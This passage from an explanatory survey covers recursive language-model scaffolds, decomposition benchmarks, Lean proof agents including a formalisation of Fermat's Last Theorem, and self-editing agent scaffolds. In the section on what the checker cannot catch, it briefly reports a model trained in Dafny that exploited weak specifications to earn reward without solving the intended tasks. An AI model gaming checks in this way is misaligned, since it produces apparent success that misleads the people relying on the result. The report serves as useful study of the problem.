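Here the full text stays in the variable, so the model can return to any line. A scaffold that summarises would have to shorten the list to fit, making it impossible to count the questions accurately. Many scaffolds also let a model hand tasks to helpers, but the model has to write out each request as text, which is workable for five requests but not for thousands. Keeping the answer in a variable also allows it to be longer than anything the model could write in one call.

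### Results by task and depth

At depth 0, the model can run code but cannot call other copies of itself. At depth 1, its code can make ordinary single calls to copies. At depth 2, those copies can have their own Python sessions and make further calls, and so on. An early version of the paper tested only depths 0 and 1. The May 2026 version adds depths 2 and 3, still far from the unlimited depth that in theory gives recursion its extra power.

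The tests cover four kinds of task. CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about software repositories. BrowseComp-Plus asks questions whose answers require evidence from several documents out of 1,000. OOLONG requires a label for nearly every line, as in the example above. OOLONG-Pairs, which the researchers wrote themselves, asks for every pair of users whose questions meet some condition. With GPT-5 as the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answering its calls, the scores out of 100 were:

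| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length (tokens) | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| Plain GPT-5 | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summarising | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Code alone (depth 0) | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.5 | 58.0 |

The plain model scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus only because the documents did not fit into its window of 272,000 tokens. Few of the documents matter, so once they are in a variable, the model can find the relevant ones mostly by searching with code. One question described a town festival named after a fish stew. GPT-5 guessed likely names, including "dinengdeng", searched for them and passed a matching article to another call, which found the answer. The run cost $0.08. An ordinary coding agent that received the input as a file scored 94.0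 on this benchmark, compared with 91.3 at depth 1, a difference of only four questions out of 150.

On OOLONG, code alone did worse than the plain model, probably because it had to guess the labels from keywords. Adding model calls raised the score from 36.0 to 56.5, the clearest case of the calls themselves improving the result.

The plain model failed almost completely on OOLONG-Pairs, even though this test has the shortest inputs. One reason may be that the answers are long. In one run, the code found 131 users who met the condition, and they form 8,515 pairs. A plain model has to write all of them token by token, whereas a program can list them with a loop. This probably explains much of the jump from 0.1 to 43.9 with code alone. Model calls raised the score further, to 58.0 at depth 1 and 76.0 at depth 3. The test has only 20 questions, so these figures are rough, but the increase with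 depth is large.

The scaffold can cost more than a plain call. On OOLONG, depth 1 cost $0.43 per question on average, compared with $0.14 for plain GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues found that the typical run was cheaper than a plain call, but a few very long runs raised the average.

Greater depth had mixed effects on Qwen3-Coder:

| Depth | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
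| 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to syntax errors, which Qwen3-Coder makes much more often than GPT-5. At greater depths more copies write code, and when one copy's code fails, its caller receives a bad answer or none. Qwen3-Coder also had trouble knowing when to stop. In one run on OOLONG-Pairs, it had the finished list in a variable after the first step, but rebuilt the list five times and then typed out a different, incorrect answer.

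The model's splits came partly from its instructions, which recommend cutting the input into chunks, calling a model on each and combining the answers, and include example code for doing this. On OOLONG, GPT-5 scored much higher with worked examples in its instructions, even when the examples came from unrelated tasks. Qwen3-Coder needed an extra warning to put many lines into each call, because it otherwise made thousands of calls for basic tasks.

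### Long problems with short inputs

The May version also tests whether the scaffold helps when the reasoning is long, rather than the input. LongCoT-mini is a set of problems with many subproblems that depend on one another, in five subjects. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 alone and in the scaffold at depth 1, with and without hints on how to decompose the problems. The table gives the percentage solved:

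| Set-up | Overall | Mathematics | Computer science | Chemistry | Chess | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 40.4 | 37.0 | 36.6 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with hints | 28.6 | 37.0 | 32.0 | 27.0 | 30.0 | 19.1 |
| Scaffold | 50.6 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 86.7 |
| Scaffold, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Despite the overall gain without hints, performance falls steeply in mathematics and computer science. The hints suggest a reason, which is that a model scores about 0% when it tries to reason through such problems in the Python session. They instruct the root to do no mathematics at all and instead to have one call list the subproblems and their dependencies. The root should then send out every subproblem whose inputs are ready, check each answer before using it, and assemble the result from the stored answers.

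These hints supply much of the method. They also include an instruction to copy each subproblem word for word, which is possible only because many of the problems already state their parts. The model therefore has to recognise and follow a given split, which is easier than finding one for a problem posed as a single question. As on GSM8K in 2022, performance depended heavily on where the split came from.

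Without the scaffold, the hints lowered GPT-5.2's overall score by ten points, although its 37.0% in mathematics was the best result in that subject. Zhang and colleagues found that the model became confused on the more programmatic tasks when it had to carry out the plan in one chain of thought.

The comparison includes no version with code but without model calls, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from recursion. Even without hints, scores improved most in chess and logic, where a short program can test many possibilities quickly. The hints forbid such programs. If GPT-5.2 obeyed the hints, the 99% scores came from delegated reasoning, but the scores alone cannot confirm that it did.

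### Code or recursion?

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues argue in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (March 2026) that recursion is not the main source of the gains. They repeated the experiments from the early version, with depths 0 and 1, then ran eight attempts per question and chose among them.

| Model and number of runs | Model calls | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
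| GPT-5, one | No | 65.2 | 89.7 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5, one | Yes | 59.5 | 86.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5, eight | No | 74.1 | 94.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5, eight | Yes | 68.9 | 92.4 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder, one | No | 53.8 | 36.3 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, one | Yes | 59.8 | 37.1 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, eight | No | 59.0 | 50.1 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder, eight | Yes | 64.9 | 59.7 | 51.8 |

The scaffold first narrows the eight runs to those that gave the most common answer. It then picks one of these by its length and the confidence the model stated at each step. As described, this choice can change the answer only when two answers tie for first place, so most of the improvement should come from ordinary voting. Alizadeh and colleagues nevertheless report that the full method does better than voting alone.

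They point out that eight runs of code alone often beat one run with model calls in about the same time. But the eight runs happen in parallel, so equal time does not mean equal computation. In a fairer comparison, between rows with the same number of runs, model calls helped Qwen3-Coder on all three benchmarks and GPT-5 on OOLONG, while GPT-5 did better without them on the other two. The original experiment found a small benefit from calls on those two, so these differences may be noise or depend on details of the set-up.

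The criticism is strongest for tasks that amount to finding a few relevant passages. On CodeQA, code alone took Qwen3-Coder from 20.0% to 53.8%, and model calls added only six points. The criticism is weaker for tasks where every line needs interpretation. Alizadeh and colleagues did not test OOLONG-Pairs, where calls and depth later proved most useful. They also found that with inputs below 131,000 tokens, the recursive scaffold often did worse than giving the model the text directly.

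Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, found the same problem in a replication of the early version, also from March. Wang used two other open models and added depth 2, which the original experiments had not yet included.

| Model and task | Plain model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, finding one item in a long text | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Kimi K2, finding one item in a long text | 100% | 90% | 90% |
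| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

DeepSeek's average time on the search task rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2. Token costs also rose steeply with the scaffold, although moving from depth 1 to depth 2 did not always raise them further. In one failure at depth 2, DeepSeek was asked to find "magic numbers" hidden in the text and instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics from its training data.

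Wang ran each condition once on 20 questions, so the losses from depth 1 to depth 2 amount to three questions at most. Kimi's drop on OOLONG with the scaffold is larger and harder to attribute to chance. DeepSeek's apparent gain there is misleading, because the plain model had found answers but scored zero for explaining them at length instead of using the required format. The OOLONG inputs were at most about 65,000 tokens long, so Wang tested the scaffold where it was least needed.

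Depth 2 hurt Wang's models and often hurt Qwen3-Coder, but depth 3 helped GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs. An extra level of recursion therefore seems worthwhile only if the model writes reliable code and the subproblems are complex enough to need splitting again.

A comparison with newer models found a similar result. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) ran two open models on eight difficult benchmarks, mostly with long inputs. Before any extra training, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 30.5 as a plain model, 36.5 with code alone and 46.1 with code and model calls, so it gained more from the calls than from the code. The older, weaker Qwen3-30B did best with no scaffold, averaging 22.6 as a plain model, 16.1 with code alone and 15.3 with code and model calls.

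The calls can also go to full coding agents, each with its own files and tools, instead of plain models. Lumer and Paul (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, gave GPT-5 such a scaffold and raised its score on OOLONG questions to 81.36%, from 71.75% with a single coding agent. Both setups used the same model, but the extra agents probably used more computation.

### Training models to delegate

Small models at first worked poorly as the root because they wrote unreliable code. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab trained Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 recorded runs by the much larger Qwen3-Coder, on tasks unrelated to the tests. In 16% of the recorded steps, Qwen3-Coder had used the command for returning an answer incorrectly, and the researchers corrected such mistakes before training. They trained Qwen3-8B only to act as the root because they reasoned that it could already handle the calls at the bottom,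 which are ordinary requests. Its score rose from 2 to 14 on BrowseComp-Plus and from 24 to 32 on OOLONG, but only from 4.3 to 5.2 on OOLONG-Pairs. Runs also became more than three times faster.

In the November paper, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab studied whether models trained on short inputs can handle longer ones. They trained Qwen3-30B by reinforcement learning, both as a plain model and in several scaffolds, then tested it on inputs 2 to 64 times as long. The plain model often did better than the recursive scaffold on the short training tasks, but its gains from training carried over poorly to long ones. The recursive scaffold did about as well on long inputs as on short ones. On tasks such as tracing connections in a graph, code alone also carried over well, because the same program works at any length. On OOLONG, success depended on calls that labelled short batches, and a longer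 input only meant more batches.

Yang and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in small transformers trained from scratch. They also proved that a model trained on whole chains of thought can predict every new chain of the same kind correctly and still fail when given one of the subproblems alone. A recursive model avoids this failure because its training includes isolated subproblems from the start.

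Training on short tasks helped much less on benchmarks that needed different kinds of splits. It raised Qwen3.8-27B's average on the eight benchmarks only from 46.1 to 48.5. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 5.5 separate examples from each benchmark and had it work out a suitable program for the root, and then invent easier tasks that the same program would solve. In some of these tasks, prepared answers replaced the model calls, which reduced the compute needed for training. RLM-27B, a version of the model trained on about 8,000 successful runs, averaged 58.5. It made at least one model call in 97% of its runs, up from 43%, and needed about a third as many steps.

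RLM-27B shows that a fairly small model can learn to use good decompositions, but a stronger model with information about the kinds of task in the test had found them. The experiment gives little evidence about whether RLM-27B could decompose an unfamiliar kind of problem itself.

A final experiment tested deeper recursion. The researchers took 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time and chained them in random groups of four, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. At that rate, it should complete about 90% of the groups. It completed 55.2% when it worked through all four tasks in one root context. A hint to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy after solving each one lowered this to 47.2%, whereas training it to do so raised it to 77.5%. The same training lowered the original Qwen3.8-27B from 19.3% to 9.9%. That model solved the individual tasks only 57.7% of the time,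 and giving each one a fresh context did not make up for this.

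## Decomposition with a proof checker

In most of the experiments so far, correct answers to the parts of a problem were not guaranteed to combine into a correct answer to the whole. Mathematical proof is an exception, because software can check it exactly. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows logically. Anyone writing a proof can type `sorry` in place of a missing part, and Lean provisionally treats that part as proved. A model can therefore outline a proof and have Lean confirm that the parts imply the theorem before it starts proving them.

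### A proof with two gaps

Take again the claim that n³ − n is always a multiple of 6. An outline in Lean can look like this:

```
theorem six_divides (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n^3 - n := by
  have h2 : 2 ∣ n^3 - n := by sorry
  have h3 : 3 ∣ n^3 - n := by sorry
  omega
```

The first line states the theorem for every n in the integers (ℤ). The symbol ∣ means "divides". Each line that begins with `have` states a part and leaves its proof open. The last line calls `omega`, a built-in procedure for integer arithmetic, which derives the theorem from the two parts. Lean accepts the outline but warns that it has gaps.

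Every whole number is either 2k or 2k + 1 for some k, which is enough to fill the first gap:

```
  have h2 : 2 ∣ n^3 - n := by
    obtain ⟨k, rfl | rfl⟩ := Int.even_or_odd' n
    · exact ⟨4*k^3 - k, by ring⟩
    · exact ⟨4*k^3 + 6*k^2 + 2*k, by ring⟩
```

If n = 2k, then n³ − n is 2(4k³ − k). If n = 2k + 1, it is 2(4k³ + 6k² + 2k). The command `ring` checks the algebra. The second gap needs three cases, one for each remainder that n can leave when divided by 3:

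```
  have h3 : 3 ∣ n^3 - n := by
    obtain ⟨k, rfl | rfl | rfl⟩ :
        ∃ k, n = 3*k ∨ n = 3*k + 1 ∨ n = 3*k + 2 := ⟨n / 3, by omega⟩
    · exact ⟨9*k^3 - k, by ring⟩
    · exact ⟨9*k^3 + 9*k^2 + 2*k, by ring⟩
    · exact ⟨9*k^3 + 18*k^2 + 11*k + 2, by ring⟩
```

With both gaps filled, the warning disappears. Two models could have done this at the same time, because neither proof uses the other.

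Lean would also have accepted the outline if it had claimed that n³ − n is divisible by 9 instead of 3, since any multiple of both 2 and 9 is a multiple of 6. But that part is false, because n = 2 gives 6. Checking an outline shows only that its parts, if true, imply the theorem. A model can waste a lot of time trying to prove a false part, but it can't end up with a false theorem, because Lean will never accept a proof of that part.

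### Hilbert, step by step

Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *HILBERT*, turned this way of working into a scaffold. A general reasoning model makes the plans, and a "prover", a smaller model trained to write Lean proofs, tries to prove individual statements. The scaffold also includes Lean itself and a search engine for Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. It works as follows:

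1. **Try a direct proof.** The prover writes four complete proofs. If Lean accepts one, the work is done.
2. **Sketch.** The reasoning model looks up useful theorems, writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language and turns it into a Lean outline with a `sorry` for each part. It uses Lean's error messages to correct mistakes.
3. **Extract the subgoals.** The reasoning model rewrites each part as a separate theorem with the assumptions it needs. It then replaces each `sorry` with a reference to the matching theorem, and Lean checks the outline again.
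4. **Prove the subgoals.** The prover gets four tries at each one. If they fail, the reasoning model judges whether the subgoal is true and correctly stated. If not, it revises the outline. Otherwise it attempts a short proof itself.
5. **Recurse.** A subgoal that is still unproved goes through the same process as the original theorem, down to five levels.
6. **Reassemble.** The scaffold joins the finished proofs to the outline. If a part remains unproved, it starts again with a new outline.

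In step 4, the prover runs before the reasoning model because it uses less compute, and a successful proof also shows that the subgoal is true.

### Results with and without decomposition

The miniF2F test consists of 244 high-school competition problems stated in Lean.

| Set-up | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, 16,384 tries | 49.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B alone, 4 tries | 74.6% |
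| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B alone, 8,192 tries | 92.2% |
| Hilbert with that prover and gpt-oss-120b | 90.8% |
| Hilbert with that prover and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% |

Decomposition raised the score from about 75% with four tries to 99.2%. Four tries is a weak baseline, because problems that needed decomposition took an average of 548 calls to the reasoning model and 391 to the prover. The prover's score with 8,192 tries suggests that the gain over plain sampling is closer to seven percentage points. Deep recursion added little, since Hilbert solved 98.4% of the problems with at most two levels of recursion.

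The choice of reasoning model mattered more. With gpt-oss-120b, a weaker open model, Hilbert did slightly worse than the prover alone with many tries. The gap between Gemini and gpt-oss-120b was much larger on PutnamBench, a set of 660 undergraduate competition problems. Hilbert solved 70.0% with Gemini and repeated attempts, 55.9% with Gemini and one attempt, and 13.3% with gpt-oss-120b. The prover solved 13.4% without decomposition.

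Varambally and colleagues recorded where the failed attempts stopped. With gpt-oss-120b, 87% stopped while the model was still writing the outline. With Gemini, 27% stopped at that stage, and the largest group, 45%, stopped at the proof of a part. The weaker model mostly could not produce a usable split, and the case for unlimited decomposition depends partly on the model being able to do so.

Even Gemini may not have discovered many proofs through decomposition. Varambally and colleagues cite a study in which reasoning models solved about 83% of PutnamBench in ordinary mathematical language. Much of Hilbert's gain therefore probably came from taking proofs the model could already find and translating them into Lean one part at a time. The translations averaged about 1,450 lines on PutnamBench, and the longest had more than 15,000.

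Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DreamProver*, ran Hilbert with newer models and a limit of two levels. Added up over their six problem sets, the numbers solved out of 303 are:

| Reasoning model | Direct proof, 32 tries | Hilbert | DreamProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 107 | 157 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 83 | 122 | 167 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 116 | 136 | 181 |

Hilbert helped the strongest model least, and on two sets of inequalities Gemini 3.1 Pro solved two fewer problems with Hilbert than without it. Part of the large gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro may have come from a specialised prover, since Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 90 of the problems on its own. DreamProver splits a theorem only once, but it has a library of fewer than 100 general lemmas (auxiliary theorems) that it learned from practice problems in the same field. Hilbert does not reuse lemmas it proved for earlier problems.

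### AlphaProof's search over single steps

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that builds a proof one step at a time instead of writing an outline first. A network proposes the next Lean command and estimates how promising the resulting position is, and a search related to Monte Carlo tree search decides which partial proof to extend. Lean runs every command and immediately rejects invalid steps. When a command splits the goal into several, the search has to prove all of them, as under an AND node.

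AlphaProof trained with reinforcement learning on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. For the hardest problems, it also kept training during the attempt. It generated many variants of the target problem, tried to prove them and learned from the successes. For a problem about n³ − n, variants might include the claim that n³ − n is even, or that n⁵ − n is a multiple of 30. Solving a variant makes the model better at problems of that kind, even if the variant is neither part of the proof nor another route to it.

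At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the competition. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Tan (2026) notes in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that no AI system had previously reached a silver-medal standard with formally checked proofs. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days of computation, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

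These numbers are not enough to tell whether single steps or outlines work better, because Hilbert's tests used different problems and models. AlphaProof's result also comes from both search and extra training on the problem being solved, so it does not measure search alone.

### Proving that programs are correct

Lean can also check proofs about software. A specification gives a condition on a program's input and another on its output, and the theorem to prove is that every permitted input leads to a correct output. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that models have had little chance to learn how to split such theorems, because hardly any text explains in ordinary language how to prove them. They trained a model with 8 billion weights to propose splits and prove the parts.

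Their scaffold rejects a split unless Lean confirms that the parts imply the goal. It also tries random inputs on each part and discards the whole split if it finds a counterexample. It then scores the remaining splits by how much simpler the parts are than the goal:

score = 1 − d̄ / d(goal)

Here d counts the logical and program operations in a statement, and d̄ is a smoothed version of the largest count among the parts. In one example, a goal with 18 operations splits into parts with 7 and 8, so the score is at most 1 − 8/18, or 0.56. A negative result counts as zero.

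Depending on the benchmark, between 45% and 59% of the proposed splits did not prove the goal, and random inputs exposed a false part in 32% to 46% of runs. Random inputs also showed that 47 of the 427 theorems in the test were false because the program did not meet its specification.

On Verina, a set of 189 tasks, Gemini-3-Flash proved 19.6% of the theorems when it wrote whole proofs, and 54.4% when GPT-5.2-Pro first split them into smaller parts. Some of that gain may reflect GPT-5.2-Pro's greater ability. GPT-OSS-120B gives a cleaner comparison because it did both the splitting and the proving, and its score rose from 20.1% to 44.9%. The trained model reached 68.8% on Verina and 62.0% on all 427 tasks, where the best existing prover reached 23.8%. None of these comparisons held the amount of computation equal.

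Tan built a similar scaffold, inspired by Hilbert. On a small pilot set, it raised the share of verified programs from 46.2% to 69.2% with the same base model. It also solved seven of 42 previously unsolved Verina tasks. Results were weak on tasks from a real cryptography library, where a proof depends on a whole repository of code.

### A graph that many agents can share

Hilbert proves one theorem at a time. A larger project needs many agents (models that work with tools over long periods) to divide the work. The simplest arrangement is a shared set of files with `sorry` placeholders. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that this fails because changing one lemma forces Lean to recompile everything that depends on it, and because agents that edit the same files interfere with one another.

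Their platform, Prove2Me, stores each statement separately from its proofs, and nobody can edit a statement after publication. A proof may import statements that are still unproved, and it then serves as an outline. Each unproved import becomes a task that an agent can take on without loading the rest of the project. Once all of a proof's imports are proved, the platform marks its statement as proved too, which can in turn complete other proofs that import that statement. The statements and proofs form a graph rather than a tree, because several proofs can import the same statement.

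An agent can also submit a disproof. In one project, an agent's outline relied on a statement that a second agent disproved. The first agent then proposed a new version with the missing boundary condition, and this version completed the branch.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that relied on a large body of earlier work. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it between 7 and 17 August, using about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each of its 29,511 theorems. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, over five times as many as Mathlib.

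Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress but then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. According to DAPLab, a Columbia University lab whose members helped build Prove2Me, the agents also duplicated work. The run succeeded after Anthropic switched to a scaffold based on Prove2Me. Agents could see which statements were still open and what depended on them, and they could search plain-language descriptions for results to reuse. The graph kept this information outside any single agent's context window. Work from the failed attempts makes up about 7% of the final proof, not counting automatically generated boilerplate.

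The top of the graph followed the human proof. If Fermat's equation had a solution, one could use it to define an elliptic curve, a type of cubic equation, with unusual properties. One branch of the proof shows that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric kind of function. Other branches use theorems of Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet to show that the form would have to be of a type that doesn't exist, and the proof is complete only if every branch succeeds.

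Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day account of the project. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Agents wrote all the other statements and usually reviewed one another's before trying to prove them. The review mattered because Lean can confirm that an outline works even if one of the statements in it is false.

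The reviews were sometimes wrong. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma based on a general argument. Another agent found a counterexample by working out a specific case, before anyone had started on a proof. That evening, after a colleague objected, an agent rechecked another lemma it had approved. The agent had assumed that two maps must be equal if multiplying them by the same number gives equal results. This can fail when numbers wrap around. On a 12-hour clock, for example, doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2. The agent decided to post a correction about an hour and a half before the whole proof was finished.

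The agents also revised the graph as they learned more. On the ninth day they found a false statement, replaced it with a correct one and finished the branch within three hours. When one approach needed difficult analysis that nobody had formalised, an agent replaced the statement with an algebraic version that could build on existing results. Estimates of difficulty changed too. A lemma labelled as a few days' work turned out to need Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated would take months. Another step, labelled as weeks' work, took two hours and sixteen minutes because an earlier proof already contained most of the hard part.

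When the platform marked the theorem as proved, Lean had checked each proof only against the statements it imported. These separate checks would not reveal a circular argument, in which two statements each rely on the other. So Anthropic recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single project. Another tool confirmed that the final statement was the intended one, and an independent version of Lean's checker accepted the whole proof.

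Working on the parts separately led to duplication. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

DAPLab sees the result as evidence that an agent's environment matters as much as the model. The failed attempts suggest the shared graph was important, but Anthropic reports no controlled comparison of scaffolds. Chen and colleagues likewise warn that their smaller projects were not a controlled comparison, because newer models and a new scaffold were introduced at the same time.

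### Following a known proof

The Fermat project is strong evidence that agents can carry out a very large decomposition. Errors did not build up over the many theorems because Lean rejected every faulty proof and the agents could try again.

It is weaker evidence that they can find one. Mathematicians had already supplied the main steps, and everyone knew the theorem was true. If a branch stalled, the agents could assume some route existed and look for a better local statement. They still had to find the lower levels themselves, because published proofs skip steps that Lean requires. This took about 533,000 small helper lemmas in addition to the 29,511 theorems. Anthropic contrasts this work with recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics.

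### What the checker cannot catch

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, suppose someone wants to state that n³ − n is always a multiple of 6, but writes n − n³ instead and uses Lean's natural numbers, which start at 0. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 2 − 8 is 0. The expression n − n³ is then 0 for every n, and the theorem reduces to the fact that 6 divides 0. Lean accepts the proof, but it doesn't establish the original claim.

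Such mistakes are common when models write the statements. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the proved statements faithfully expressed the original mathematics. Training can make the problem worse. Tan used reinforcement learning to train a model in Dafny, another language for verified programs, and its average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. But the model had learned to exploit weak specifications by writing programs that satisfied them without solving the intended tasks.

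Prove2Me addresses this by having people check the main theorem, the definitions it uses and a few milestones. To help them, an agent that has not seen the source translates the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the two versions. The thousands of statements in between don't need this check. If one of them doesn't mean what its author intended, it either still helps to prove the main theorem or leaves a gap that Lean will report. The Fermat proof had a further advantage because its final statement uses only elementary arithmetic, not definitions that the agents wrote. Some intermediate results are still easy to misread. For instance, the theorem labelled Ribet's covers only the cases that the proof needs.

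A true subgoal can also be useless. An outline could prove that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 from the single part "n³ − n is a multiple of 6", and Lean would accept it. *Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025) gives a less obvious example, a five-part outline that GPT-5 wrote for the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. The first two parts both state the trivial fact that the product of the primes up to n exists, and the fifth restates the whole theorem. The outline's last line uses only the fifth part, so the split makes the problem easier only if the scaffold lets a model assume the earlier parts when it tries to prove the fifth.

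Li and colleagues rule out the most obvious cases by requiring the proof to use every part and giving a score of zero to any split that repeats the goal. But counting operations is a crude way to measure difficulty, because a statement with few operations, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, can be very hard to prove.

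## Scaffolds that models write or organise themselves

In the Fermat project, agents split the theorem into thousands of statements, but people had built the platform that stored the statements and tracked which were still open. A language model can also produce this kind of structure itself. Self-generated scaffolding means that the model writes, rewrites or organises the scaffold, where a person would otherwise have designed it in advance. It takes three main forms:

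| Form | What the model produces | Basis for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the scaffold | New code for the program that calls the model | Scores on a set of test tasks |
| Evolving solutions | New programs for one particular problem | A score that ordinary code computes |
| Dividing work during a task | Assignments for copies of itself | Tests, reviews by other copies, or a proof checker |

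All three leave the model's weights unchanged. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, call this kind of change "inference refinement" and distinguish it from "model optimization", which updates the weights. They count a process as self-improvement only if it runs without continuous human supervision and each round builds on the results of earlier ones.

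### An improver that improves itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Self-Taught Optimizer* (2023). They began with an improver, a short program that takes another program and a scoring function, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since an improver is also a program, it can work on its own code. The researchers scored an improver by the average quality of the programs it produced on sample tasks. If I is the improver, M the language model and û this average, each round computes

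I_new = I_old(û, I_old, M)

The main task was to work out which digits in a string of 0s and 1s determine a yes-or-no label when some of the labels are wrong. The average improver got better from round to round with GPT-4 but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-4 wrote improvers that used beam search, genetic algorithms and other standard search methods.

The researchers then tested one of the improved versions on five tasks that had not been used to select it, and the improvement carried over by very different amounts. On satisfiability, the kind of problem in the Alice and Carol puzzle, its programs scored 75%, compared with 21% for the original improver. The scores were 74% and 59% on a problem about dividing a network in two, and 22% and 21% on an assignment problem.

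### From an archive of scaffolds to an agent that edits itself

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) used a fixed outer program to search for better scaffolds. GPT-4 read an archive of earlier scaffolds and their scores, then wrote a new scaffold in Python. The program ran the new scaffold on test questions, using GPT-3.5 to answer them, and added the scaffold and its score to the archive. The best scaffolds beat hand-designed ones by 13.6 points on a reading test and 14.4 points on multilingual mathematics problems.

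Scaffolds found on the multilingual problems also did better on GSM8K, by 25.9 points, and on a version of it with larger numbers, by 13.2 points. All three tests consist of school mathematics, so the scaffolds were transferred between fairly similar tasks. The search rewarded only accuracy, so a scaffold could score well partly by calling the model more often.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has a coding agent rewrite its own code. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, which changes its own program only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are hopeless for a language model's scaffold, so the newer system runs tests instead. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop, which ran for 80 rounds:

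1. **Choose a parent.** The program picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. **Edit.** The parent reads logs of its attempts at a benchmark, proposes a new feature and changes its own Python code.
3. **Test.** The new agent attempts 10 tasks, and promising agents go on to 50 and then 200.
4. **Store.** Agents that still work join the archive, where later rounds can build on them.

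The first agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a command line and an editing tool. On SWE-bench, the collection of software issues used in the sampling experiments, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had added more precise editing tools and a step that generates several solutions and compares them.

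Two variants help to explain the SWE-bench gain. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so later agents' improvements could not improve the editing, and the best score was 39%. In the other, each round had to build on the latest agent instead of choosing from the archive, and the best score was 23%. In this comparison, being able to choose from many earlier agents helped more than self-editing did.

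### Do the gains transfer?

The evolved SWE-bench scaffold also worked with other models. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19% to 59.5% and that of OpenAI's o3-mini from 23% to 33%. But the original scaffold had only two tools, so these comparisons do not show that the evolved scaffold was better than one a skilled engineer would have written.

There is less evidence about new problems. The 50% score on SWE-bench comes from the same tasks that guided the search, and picking the highest scorer from many candidates favours lucky ones. Suppose 80 scaffolds each have a true success rate of 50% and are tested on 200 tasks. Chance would typically move a score by about 3.5 points, and the luckiest scaffold would score about 58% or 59% if their errors were independent. Luck alone can't explain a rise of 30 points, but it could easily account for the last few. The Polyglot figures are more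 reliable, because the search used only a small part of that benchmark and the researchers then tested the result on all of it.

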